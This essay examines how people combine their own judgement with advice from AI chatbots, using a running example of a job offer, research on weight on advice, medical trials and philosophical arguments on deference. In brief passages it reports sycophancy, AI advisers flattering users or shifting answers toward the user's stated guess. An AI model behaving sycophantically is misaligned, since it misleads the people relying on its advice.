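# How people should use a highly capable advisory AI in their decisions

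## What an advisory AI is and the range of ways to use it

An advisory AI gives a person information, considerations or recommendations, and the person makes the decision. The advisory AIs most people use are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. Other examples are programs that suggest diagnoses to doctors and smart glasses that show the wearer the next step of a repair.

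An AI agent, by contrast, carries out the task itself. For example, a system advises when it answers the question "should I accept this job?" and acts when it sends the acceptance. The same chatbot can do both, so "advisory" describes a use rather than a product. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) makes a roughly similar distinction between "asking", which covers messages that seek information or clarification, and "doing", which covers messages that request an output or a finished task. The two distinctions don't match exactly, since a request to draft a resignation letter counts as doing even though the person still decides whether to send it.

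People are more reluctant to let an AI act for them than to consult it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 adults in the US and UK three AI advisers working on everyday dilemmas. They then asked which adviser each person would consult on a new task, allow to draft a message for review, or allow to act on their behalf. Participants chose "none of them" 12% of the time for consulting and 38% of the time for acting. The tasks were hypothetical, so these figures measure only stated willingness.

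People can keep the final decision without exercising any judgment. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and noted a shared assumption that the human stays in control and bears responsibility for the final choice. Someone who approves every recommendation unread meets this condition only on paper.

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which lists practical guidance among the leading uses and reports that "asking" is still the largest category outside work. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% said they use chatbots and 24% said they use them daily. One in five had used them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support or advice.

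The best count of how often people ask an AI for help with decisions comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It searched about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, for people asking what they themselves should do ("Should I…?"), leaving out requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%, qualified, and 26% of those concerned work and careers. Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public, and a transcript does not show what the person did next. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites some evidence of what people do next, from work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

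The advisers are also improving quickly. Anthropic (2026) opened its usage data to three outside research groups, and one of them, the evaluation organisation METR, found that newer Claude models save programmers significantly more time than older ones. Progress in personal advice is harder to measure. The Anthropic guidance researchers tracked one fault, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with or flatter the person who asks. They found it in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from spring 2026, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. These findings don't measure how often advice about a job or a marriage turns out well.

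### From continuous direction to not asking

Dana, for example, has a secure job in the town where her parents live and an offer of a better-paid one three hours away. She could use an advisory AI for this decision in at least six ways.

The heaviest use is continuous direction, in which the adviser proposes nearly every step and Dana carries it out. It suggests what to write to the recruiter, what salary to name, and how to reply when the recruiter hesitates. Scott Alexander's short story *The Whispering Earring* imagines an extreme version, but a modest one already exists for practical tasks. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research on the devices, describes an assistant called Satori whose guidance goes wrong when the wearer does something outside the camera's view. If it checks with the wearer often enough to prevent such errors, it interrupts the task. Dana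 would have the same problem if her adviser heard her calls with the recruiter but not her talks with her parents. It would either direct her without knowing what her parents said or interrupt her to ask.

She might prefer an adviser that speaks up without being asked. It might read her email, for example, and point out that the new contract has a much longer notice period. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) distinguishes three settings for such a system: it can stay silent, ask whether help is welcome, or help at once. The system handles the user's own requests separately. In Dana's case, it could offer to compare the two contracts, or it could show her the comparison at once, whether or not she wanted to see it that evening.

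Or Dana could start every exchange herself and ask about everything, including whether to reply today, whether to mention the offer to her manager, and what to wear to the second interview. Few people seem to do this so far. In the Pew Research Center survey, 4% of adults said they use chatbots almost constantly, and that figure includes use for entertainment and office work.

A more guarded practice is to decide first and then check. Dana writes down which way she leans and why before she asks the AI. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which people who saw the recommendation first decided faster and felt more confident, while people who committed to a provisional answer first were less likely to accept wrong recommendations. Most of the laboratory evidence also concerns people who decide first. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed,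 participants judged alone, saw the advice and then revised, because without a first answer the experimenter cannot tell what the advice changed. The results may not apply well to people who ask before thinking, as chatbot users surely often do.

Under occasional consultation Dana decides alone by default and asks the adviser about selected decisions. The job offer qualifies; the interview clothes do not.

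Last, she can leave the adviser out altogether, though that is harder than it used to be. In the Pew survey, 51% of adults said they do not use chatbots, but 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least a tenth of adults read AI answers without using a chatbot.

### Five separate choices

These six uses involve five choices that a person can make separately: how often to take advice, who starts the exchange, whether the advice comes before or after the person has formed a view, whether the AI gives a verdict or considerations, and how binding the advice is. A single scale from a lot of advice to none would combine these choices.

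Suppose Dana's colleague Tom has the same offer, and both get advice from an AI assistant three times in the week before the deadline. Tom's assistant raises the subject before he has thought about it and recommends accepting, and he has already resolved to do whatever it recommends. Dana starts each conversation herself, after writing down her own view. She asks what she has overlooked and treats the reply as one more opinion. A survey of chatbot use would probably put them in the same category. This seriously limits what the usage figures above can show, because nearly all of them measure little besides frequency.

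An advisory AI can give a verdict, which tells the person what to believe or do ("take the job"), or considerations, which are facts, options or arguments that leave the conclusion open. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between asking an AI to decide and asking it for help in deciding. Computer scientists have designed systems to offer considerations. Tim Miller, for example, proposed "evaluative AI", decision aids that lay out evidence for and against each option and make no recommendation.

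An AI can also offer considerations at different levels of a decision. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes three levels: picking among the options, picking a strategy for choosing, and setting the goals, options and criteria. At the first level, Dana asks which job is better. At the second, she asks whether to score the jobs against each other or rule out any that fails some minimum. At the third, she asks whether the question is about jobs at all, or about how near she wants to live to her parents. An adviser that never gives a verdict can still have a lot of influence at the third level, because setting the criteria often settles the answer. I would therefore not assume that "considerations only" means light use.

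A person may also agree with an adviser's recommendation but not its reasons, and vice versa. In the Park experiment, researchers used each participant's answers to a values questionnaire to build three advisers. The first recommended the option those values favoured, for reasons the participant would share. The second recommended the same option for reasons foreign to the participant, and the third gave reasons the participant would share but recommended the opposite option. When asked which adviser they would rather consult, participants chose the third most often, in 40% of selections, compared with roughly 30% for each of the others. The margin is modest, and the researchers inferred the "favoured" option from questionnaire scores, not from a choice the participant had made. Still, the result suggests that many people who ask for advice want something other than agreement.

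People can ask an AI for advice out of idle curiosity, promise to obey whatever it says, or treat its answer as binding to some degree in between. Researchers measure part of this range as the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first judgement towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Most users seem to fall somewhere in the middle. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, another group that Anthropic gave access to its data, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it. The quality of the reasons given for advice also matters. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

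People can change how they use an advisory AI over time. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a wearer who welcomes detailed guidance while learning a task, wants only occasional reminders later, and sometimes turns the guidance off.

### The goods that pull against each other

The right amount of advice depends on more than whether the adviser makes better decisions than the person. The person's unaided performance, meaning how well they do a task without the adviser, also matters in its own right. If the adviser words Dana's salary negotiation for her, she probably gets a better deal this month but less practice for the next negotiation, when she may have to manage alone.

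Independent judgement is a different good from skill. Dana may negotiate superbly and still have lost the habit of asking whether a recommendation suits her. Another good is ownership of the decision. If the new job goes badly, it matters whether she can recall her own reasons for taking it or only that the chatbot recommended it. Some people will care about this a great deal and others hardly at all, and neither group is obviously mistaken.

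The remaining good is the freedom to stop using the adviser, whether because it has become worse or more expensive or simply because one wants to. That freedom depends partly on what other help is available. In the guidance conversations that Anthropic studied, 22% of people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional. Others said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. For them, heavy use may be the best option they have and also the hardest to give up.

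### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers mostly judge how people use advice by two errors: over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the pair to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse of automation. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe behaviour rather than attitude, since a person can distrust a system and still follow it because they are short of time.

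The cases that reveal most are those in which the person and the adviser start out disagreeing and one of them is right:

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |

Older studies also count a case as over-reliance when a person had already made the same mistake as the adviser before seeing the advice, even though the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis describe an approach by Schemmer and colleagues that avoids this by looking only at disagreements and computing two rates. If a person starts out wrong in 40 cases where the adviser is right, and switches in 30 of them, their rate of correct reliance on the AI is 30/40, or 75%. If the same person starts out right in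 10 cases where the adviser is wrong, and keeps their answer in 4 of them, their rate of correct self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. A single accuracy score would hide that this person usually accepts good advice but often fails to resist bad advice.

Every row of the table contains the words "right" and "wrong", so using it requires an answer key. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of key can change the results. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI, and the researchers scored the same decisions against two expert keys. Over-reliance made up 15.6% of the AI-assisted decisions under the public image collection's labels, but 7.8% under the grades of a new panel of three radiology readers.

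Part of that drop came from the researchers leaving out 23 images that the panel judged too ambiguous to call. But on the remaining 27 images, changing the key alone moved the figure from 11.4% to 7.8%. Although the students' decisions were the same, under the new key 101 decisions to agree with the AI on three images changed from over-reliance to correct reliance, and 51 on two other images changed the opposite way. We can't simply trust the newer key either, because the panel's members agreed only slightly before they met to discuss the images.

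Unlike these knee X-rays, Dana's job offer has no correct answer against which to check the advice. If she takes the job and is unhappy, the advice to take it may still have been sound given what anyone knew at the time, and she will never see how the year would have gone if she had stayed. Some parts of her decision do have right answers, such as what the contract says about notice or how much tax she would pay, and she can over-rely on advice about those in the ordinary sense. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance on the rest is harder to detect and may matter more.

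They also distinguish over-reliance from overdependence, which is a lasting habit of substituting the system's output for one's own judgement and learning. They note that either can occur without the other. Someone who follows flawless advice for ten years never over-relies on it but may end up unable to decide without it.

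## How much weight to give the advice

Dana can only accept or reject a recommendation to take the job, but when the advice is a number she can also move part of the way towards it. Psychologists measure how far people move with the judge-advisor experiment, in which people make an estimate, see the advice and revise. Suppose Dana wants to know how long the drive would be from the new job to her parents' house. She guesses 200 minutes, sees an estimate of 180 and settles on 185. Her weight on advice is the distance she moved divided by the distance between her first guess and the advice:

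weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (185 − 200) / (180 − 200) = 0.75

Someone who moves away from the advice has a negative weight, but researchers usually record it as 0. This biases the averages upwards, as Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, though probably not by much.

### What people do with advice

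Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice a mean weight of 0.39, keeping well over half of their first judgement. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. One common explanation is that people know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's.

Participants gave more weight to advisers who were described more favorably. The weight was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested good advice, such as an expert's. It is less clear whether people respond to the advice's actual accuracy, because the researchers could score that for only about a third of their results. People also relied more on advice when the question was uncertain or a matter of opinion. With a neutrally described adviser, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer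 and 55% on questions such as stock forecasts or ratings of a service. Many of the questions people ask chatbots are closer to the second kind.

All of those studies predate ChatGPT. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises two opposite tendencies found in research on algorithms. In algorithm aversion, people discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than the available human. In algorithm appreciation, laypeople give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

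Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025), in *Seeing Things Differently*, found something like algorithm appreciation. They asked 275 people to estimate how many objects were in a jar. All the advice came from earlier human participants, but the researchers told 75 people that it came from an AI. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.38 to 0.39 when it was labeled as human and 0.46 to 0.49 when it was labeled as AI. Both were below the weight that would have minimized errors.

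The ranking isn't stable, however. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course made forecasts as managers of an imaginary city. The mean weight they gave to advice was 0.38 for the city's own AI system, 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. A second calculation, which gives more influence to rounds with large disagreements, produced 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55 from the same rounds, putting the city's AI first. The margins of error overlap widely in both calculations.

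A larger experiment suggests why the results vary. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave people identical advice on four tasks and changed only whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from humans. More people used the advice with the AI label when identifying a painting's period, naming the city in a photograph and estimating a stranger's income. More used it with the human label when detecting sarcasm, which 80% of participants thought people were better at. Those who used the advice changed their answers by about as much under either label. People seem to have considered which source was likely to be good at the task, rather than preferring AI or humans in general.

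Averages also hide what individuals do. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, general practitioners gave an algorithm's advice a mean weight of 0.54, one of the highest on record, yet they ignored it completely in 29% of their responses. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits Soll and Larrick with the point that a middling average can come from people who compromise or from a mix of people who ignore the advice and people who copy it.

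*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 200 participants drew up plans. Those who were more confident in themselves relied less on the AI's suggestions, which makes sense only if more confident people are also more capable.

Liking advice is different from giving it weight. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) decided how much money to donate after talking to a language model, a person or nobody, and donations did not differ between the three groups. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 queries, so its advice in conversation may have been much milder than its own choice.

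### The best weight for two estimates

Whether a weight of 0.39 is too low depends on how large each party's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated. Suppose Dana's estimates and the AI's are both unbiased, meaning neither is too high or too low on average. Let s_h be the typical size of Dana's error (its standard deviation) and s_a the typical size of the AI's. Let r be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together.

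If Dana gives the AI a weight of w, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the AI's. The average square of that final error is

V = (1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

V is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, and solving for that point gives the best weight:

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

Suppose Dana's guesses about driving times are typically off by 10 minutes and the AI's by 5, so s_h = 10 and s_a = 5. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight for the AI's guess is 100/125, or 0.8. V is then 0.04 × 100 + 0.64 × 25 = 20, and the combined guess is typically off by √20, or about 4.5 minutes. The AI is twice as accurate as Dana but gets four times the weight, because the formula uses the squares of the errors.

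Here is how that compares with other things Dana might do:

| What Dana does | Typical error if r = 0 | Typical error if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her own guess | 10 | 10 |
| Copies the AI half the time, ignores it half the time | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Gives the AI the usual weight of 0.39 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| Averages the two estimates | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Copies the AI | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Uses the best weight | 4.5 (w = 0.8) | 5.0 (w = 1) |

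Averaging feels fair and nearly halves Dana's error, but it is worse than copying the AI. She would be unlikely to notice this, since any of these uses of the advice beats her own guess. When the person and the AI are equally accurate (s_h = s_a), the best weight is 0.5 for any correlation below 1. Bailey and colleagues use 50% as their benchmark for this sort of reason, but it is far too low when the adviser is much better than the person. If Dana's errors are unrelated to the AI's, averaging beats copying the AI only while her typical error is less than about 1.7 times the AI's.

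At r = 0.5, the best weight is 75/75, or 1, so Dana's guess adds nothing. This happens whenever r equals s_a/s_h. At higher correlations the formula gives a weight above 1, which means moving past the AI's answer, away from her own guess. This makes sense if her errors are mostly larger versions of the AI's, because a guess above the AI's then suggests that the AI's answer is also too high. Nobody knows r well enough to try this with a chatbot.

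Some overlap is likely, however. Dana may have read some of the same websites that the AI learned from. If she mentions her guess before asking, a sycophantic AI may also shift its answer towards her guess. Combining her guess with that answer would then count the guess twice.

Experts seem to be bad at accounting for the overlap between an AI's information and their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues on radiologists with AI assistance. The radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight, and in the model that best fit their behavior, they also ignored the overlap. When the AI is more accurate than the expert, ignoring the overlap is another way of giving its advice too little weight.

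### When the answer is yes or no

A different calculation applies when the question is yes or no. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 76, only the AI is right on 19, only the person is right on 4, and both are wrong on 1. They disagree on 23 questions, and the AI is right on about 83% of those. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time.

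Philosophers use similar track-record arithmetic to argue that an expert's conclusion should replace one's own reasons. A more limited conclusion is that disagreement alone is a poor reason to overrule the AI. The person who always follows it gets 95 questions right. To do better, they must overrule it correctly more often than wrongly, but when they disagree with it, they are right on only 4 questions and the AI is right on 19. Suppose they are quite perceptive and overrule it on 3 of those 4 questions, but also on 4 of the 19. They then get 94 right, one fewer than if they had always followed the AI.

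Real overseers may not recognize when an algorithm's advice is poor. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

To overrule the AI, a person therefore needs evidence specific to the case. The odds in a disagreement are 19 to 4 in the AI's favour, so the evidence must be about five times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. For example, the person might be right more than 95% of the time on this kind of question, or the AI might be right less than 80% of the time. Feeling sure is enough only if the person is right much more often than usual when they feel sure.

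Dropping the assumption of independence usually strengthens the case for following the AI. If the person is also wrong on half of the questions the AI gets wrong, the AI is right in 87.5% of disagreements.

Kovach and colleagues tested how people respond to such recommendations. In their experiment, 377 participants looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person pictured was over 21. They then saw an AI's recommendation, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, someone who is 95% sure and hears the opposite from an AI that is right 75% of the time should drop to about 86%. Someone at 50% should move much further, to 75% or 25% depending on the recommendation.

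Participants instead shifted their views most when the AI contradicted a belief they had called nearly certain, and less when they had been undecided. This held whether or not the researchers had told them how accurate the AI was. Perhaps they had no strong grounds for their near-certainty and remembered this when the AI disagreed. If so, people's stated confidence is a poor guide to when they should overrule an adviser.

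### Private information

The best evidence for overruling an AI is usually private information, which is something relevant that the person knows and the AI doesn't. Suppose Dana knows that repairs to a bridge near her parents' house add 25 minutes to the drive, and that the AI's estimate of 180 minutes leaves them out. Her first guess, with the bridge in mind, was 215. The sensible final answer is about 205, the AI's estimate plus the delay. Averaging her guess with the AI's estimate would give 197.5, which includes only part of the delay.

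By the formula, Dana's move from 215 to 205 is a weight on advice of only 0.29. An experimenter might conclude that she discounts advice, although she accepted everything the AI contributed. Low weights are good evidence of under-reliance only when the person and the adviser have the same information, as they do in many laboratory tasks but few private decisions.

Private information also has to be something the AI hasn't taken into account. If the 180-minute estimate already includes the bridge, adding 25 minutes introduces an error. Dana can often find out whether it does by mentioning the bridge and seeing if the answer changes.

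Liu and Sinchaisri model a related situation in which the answer depends partly on common facts and partly on the person's circumstances. The adviser can see only the common facts, and the person hasn't worked out what their circumstances imply. Suppose an adviser that could see everything should get a weight of 0.8. If half of the uncertainty comes from personal circumstances, the weight falls to 0.67, and if nine-tenths does, it falls to 0.29. In their model, a personal AI that knows the user's history gains part of the influence that the other adviser loses. If Dana's assistant could read her email, it would lack less of what she knows than if it saw only her question.

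People can account for such differences when they are easy to see. In the jar experiment, Kumar and colleagues showed participants the angle from which the adviser had looked at the jar. A side view is good for counting stacked disks, for example, while a view from above is better for cylinders. Participants gave the advice more weight when the adviser had the better view, but still less than they should have.

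*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a less encouraging finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people with private information weigh AI advice naively. They give it a similar weight in every case, though the weight should depend on how much their private information matters. Chatbot users often can't tell which facts an answer took into account, which is harder to judge than the angle of a camera.

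### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

A person with an adviser often does worse than the better of the two would alone, although in theory the person could always do at least as well by copying whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI.

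The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and their input made the combination less accurate than the AI alone. People were better than the AI at identifying birds, and the combination beat both.

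Most of these experiments used older, narrower systems, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Newer trials have tested doctors with large language models, and the most useful ones also report how the model did alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group.

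*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from the advice. The trial randomly assigned 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult cases with or without suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. The paper also summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways for doctors to work with an AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources.

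The last column of the table shows how far the combination's score moved from the person's score toward the AI's, as a share of the distance between them. This is roughly equivalent to the weight on advice for a whole group. The raw percentages aren't comparable between rows because the trials used different questions and scoring.

| Study and task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
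|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabrera, bird identification | 81% | 90% | 73% | beat both |
| Cabrera, fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% | 78% |
| Goh, general diagnosis | 74% | 76% | about 90% | 13% |
| Everett, general diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% | 47% or 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 71% | 83% | about 87% | 71% |

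In all four medical trials, doctors who received AI advice scored lower than the AI alone. The advice also does not always clearly improve accuracy. In the radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), two formats of advice raised accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 points over no advice, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

Under-reliance explains most of the gap in the kidney trial. Clinicians initially gave 178 wrong answers where GPT-5's suggestion was right, and they corrected only 85 of them. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Training may help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without.

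The dermatology study allows a closer check on the yes-or-no calculation. In 736 decisions, only the AI was right at first in 171 and only the physician in 48. The AI was therefore right in 78% of these cases, slightly more than the 74% expected if their errors were independent. Both were wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected under independence, so their errors tended to overlap. The physicians adopted the AI's right answer in 110 of the 171 cases and kept their own in 31 of the 48. Copying the AI throughout would have corrected another 61 answers but lost those 31 right ones.

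The physicians could judge each answer partly by the sources the AI cited. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 92.9% when at least one source seemed to support it. Because 65.8% is below the physicians' own average, overruling the AI in those cases may well have been reasonable, unless the questions were also harder for people. When the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own right answers in 23 of 25 cases if its sources looked unhelpful, but in only 8 of 23 if a source seemed to support the wrong answer. These samples are small, but evidence about a particular answer seems to influence physicians strongly, even when it misleads them.

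These trials can show only so much about real practice, because the doctor and the AI read the same written case, which leaves the doctor with almost no private information. A doctor in a clinic has seen the patient walk in, and may know that they rarely take their tablets. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of clinical studies in which language models beat humans in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Some of those models are surely out of date. Still, the trials with written cases are strong evidence for deferring to an AI that has the whole file, but much weaker evidence when the AI is missing information.

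### As the AI gets stronger

The value of a person's general judgement falls very quickly as the AI improves. Suppose Dana's typical error stays at 10 minutes while the AI's falls from 5 to 2. The best weight on the AI's estimate rises from 0.8 to 0.96. Including her guess now reduces the typical error by only about two seconds, and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors would remove that gain. A simple average of the two estimates would have a typical error of 5.1 minutes, more than twice the AI's.

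The yes-or-no case changes in the same way. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the person still 80%, the AI is right in 96% of their disagreements. Evidence five times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right would be just enough to make a 95% adviser more likely wrong than right, but a 99% adviser would still have an 83% chance of being right.

The dermatology study used an AI that was far from the strongest available. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers, and report that GPT-5 with the same sources answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. With GPT-5, physicians would have fallen further behind the AI unless they adopted its answers more readily. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed are consistent with this, since people and AI together outperformed either alone mostly on tasks where people were better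 than the AI, and there are fewer such tasks each year.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of their experiments tried this, and the average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could have been due to chance. For a decision like Dana's, the natural division is for her to supply facts the AI doesn't have and rely on it for the estimate. Her knowledge of the bridge corrects the estimate by 25 minutes whether the AI's typical error is 5 minutes or 1, but her general sense of how long drives take soon adds almost nothing as the AI improves.

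## Whether advice should replace one's own reasons

Dana has already listed her own reasons for and against the job when the AI recommends taking it. She can add the recommendation to her list as one more reason, perhaps the strongest, or she can let it replace the list. Philosophers call this replacement pre-emption. Its main rival is the total evidence view, on which an authority's conclusion is a strong reason to weigh along with one's own. The weighting formula above assumes the total evidence view, since it always includes Dana's own guess.

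### Raz on authority

Most of the debate goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asked what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. On his account, one person has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by treating the first's directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Suppose Dana has good reason to pay the right amount of tax. If she would get closer to that amount by doing what an accountant tells her than by reading the tax rules, the accountant has authority over her about tax, but not necessarily about where she should live.

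Raz also held that a directive replaces the reasons behind it. His example was an arbitrator who hears both sides of a dispute and decides. The decision is meant to sum up the reasons the two sides put forward, so anyone who weighs it together with those reasons counts them twice. A directive replaces only the reasons that the authority was supposed to consider, and it replaces them only as grounds for action. Raz saw nothing wrong with going over the merits again, provided one still acts on the decision.

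In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz adds a further condition: following an authority is justified only on matters where getting the answer right counts for more than deciding for oneself. A matchmaking program might be more likely than Dana to choose her a good husband, but many people would still say that the choice is hers to make, even if she makes it badly. Her tax return is different, because working it out alone has almost no value to her. Raz offers no formula for sorting the cases. But the condition matters more as advisers improve. As an AI gets better, Dana would do better by following it in more areas of her life, and eventually the value of deciding for herself may be the only reason in Raz's account not to follow it.

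Stephen Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. Knowing best does not give an accountant a right to Dana's obedience, or any standing to hold her to account if she ignores the advice. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) raises a related doubt about whether experts' opinions bind anyone's beliefs at all. Defenders of an advisory AI can concede this, because they can claim that Dana would do better by following a chatbot without claiming that she owes it obedience.

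### From action to belief

Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher of knowledge and religion, applied Raz's account to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) holds that when an authority believes something, that is a reason to believe it which replaces one's other reasons on the matter. Someone counts as an authority for a person who conscientiously judges either that believing what the authority believes is more likely to lead them to the truth than working it out themselves, or that the belief they form by doing so is more likely to survive their own later reflection.

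Much of her argument is against the idea that a self-governing person relies on their own judgement. She argues that everyone has to trust their own faculties, because any attempt to prove them reliable has to use them. To be consistent, people must then also trust others with similar faculties, some of whom are better placed to find the truth. Believing on authority therefore follows from governing oneself well, and one still judges for oneself who is an authority.

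The authority doesn't have to be a person. Zagzebski mentions satellite navigation, and a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* notes that even a strategy can replace someone's own attempt to get at the truth. She thinks trust between persons adds something a navigation system can't provide, but her basic case for deference would apply to an AI whether or not it has beliefs in the full sense.

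The main argument for pre-emption, which Raz illustrated with advice on buying and selling shares, is about track records. Suppose an adviser is right more often than you, and you give its opinion extra weight but don't always follow it. You will make mistakes at the adviser's rate when you follow it, but at your old, higher rate when you follow your own view. You therefore match the adviser's record only if you follow it every time.

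In the earlier yes-or-no example, suppose the person follows their own judgment in half of the disagreements, without being able to tell which ones they are right about. They should get 87 or 88 answers out of 100 correct, which is clearly better than the 80 they would get alone but well short of the adviser's 95.

Raz acknowledged that his argument assumes you have no further information about when the adviser is wrong. The argument is also weaker for numerical estimates, because you can choose a number between your own and the adviser's. But Dana gained little by combining her estimate of the driving time with the AI's, and she would gain less with a better AI.

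A better argument for pre-emption may be that people weigh advice badly. The physicians in the dermatology study could combine the AI's answers with everything they knew, and they still did worse than if they had copied those answers. The total evidence view describes what someone who weighs evidence ideally would do. People who know they weigh it poorly might do better with a simpler rule, such as adopting the AI's answer.

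Arnon Keren, who accepts pre-emption but not this defence of it, points out that belief differs from buying shares because an investor can only sell or not sell, while a believer can also suspend judgement, giving up the chance of a truth to avoid a falsehood. Zagzebski replies that the authority can recommend suspending judgement too, and that one's record will still be better if one follows it whether it recommends belief, disbelief or suspension. She grants that a person who hates error more than they love truth should suspend judgement more often. In the yes-or-no example, the AI is right in 19 disagreements for every 4 it gets wrong, so suspending judgement beats following it only if a false belief is nearly five times as bad as a true one is good. In any case, Dana's offer lapses if she suspends judgement past Friday.

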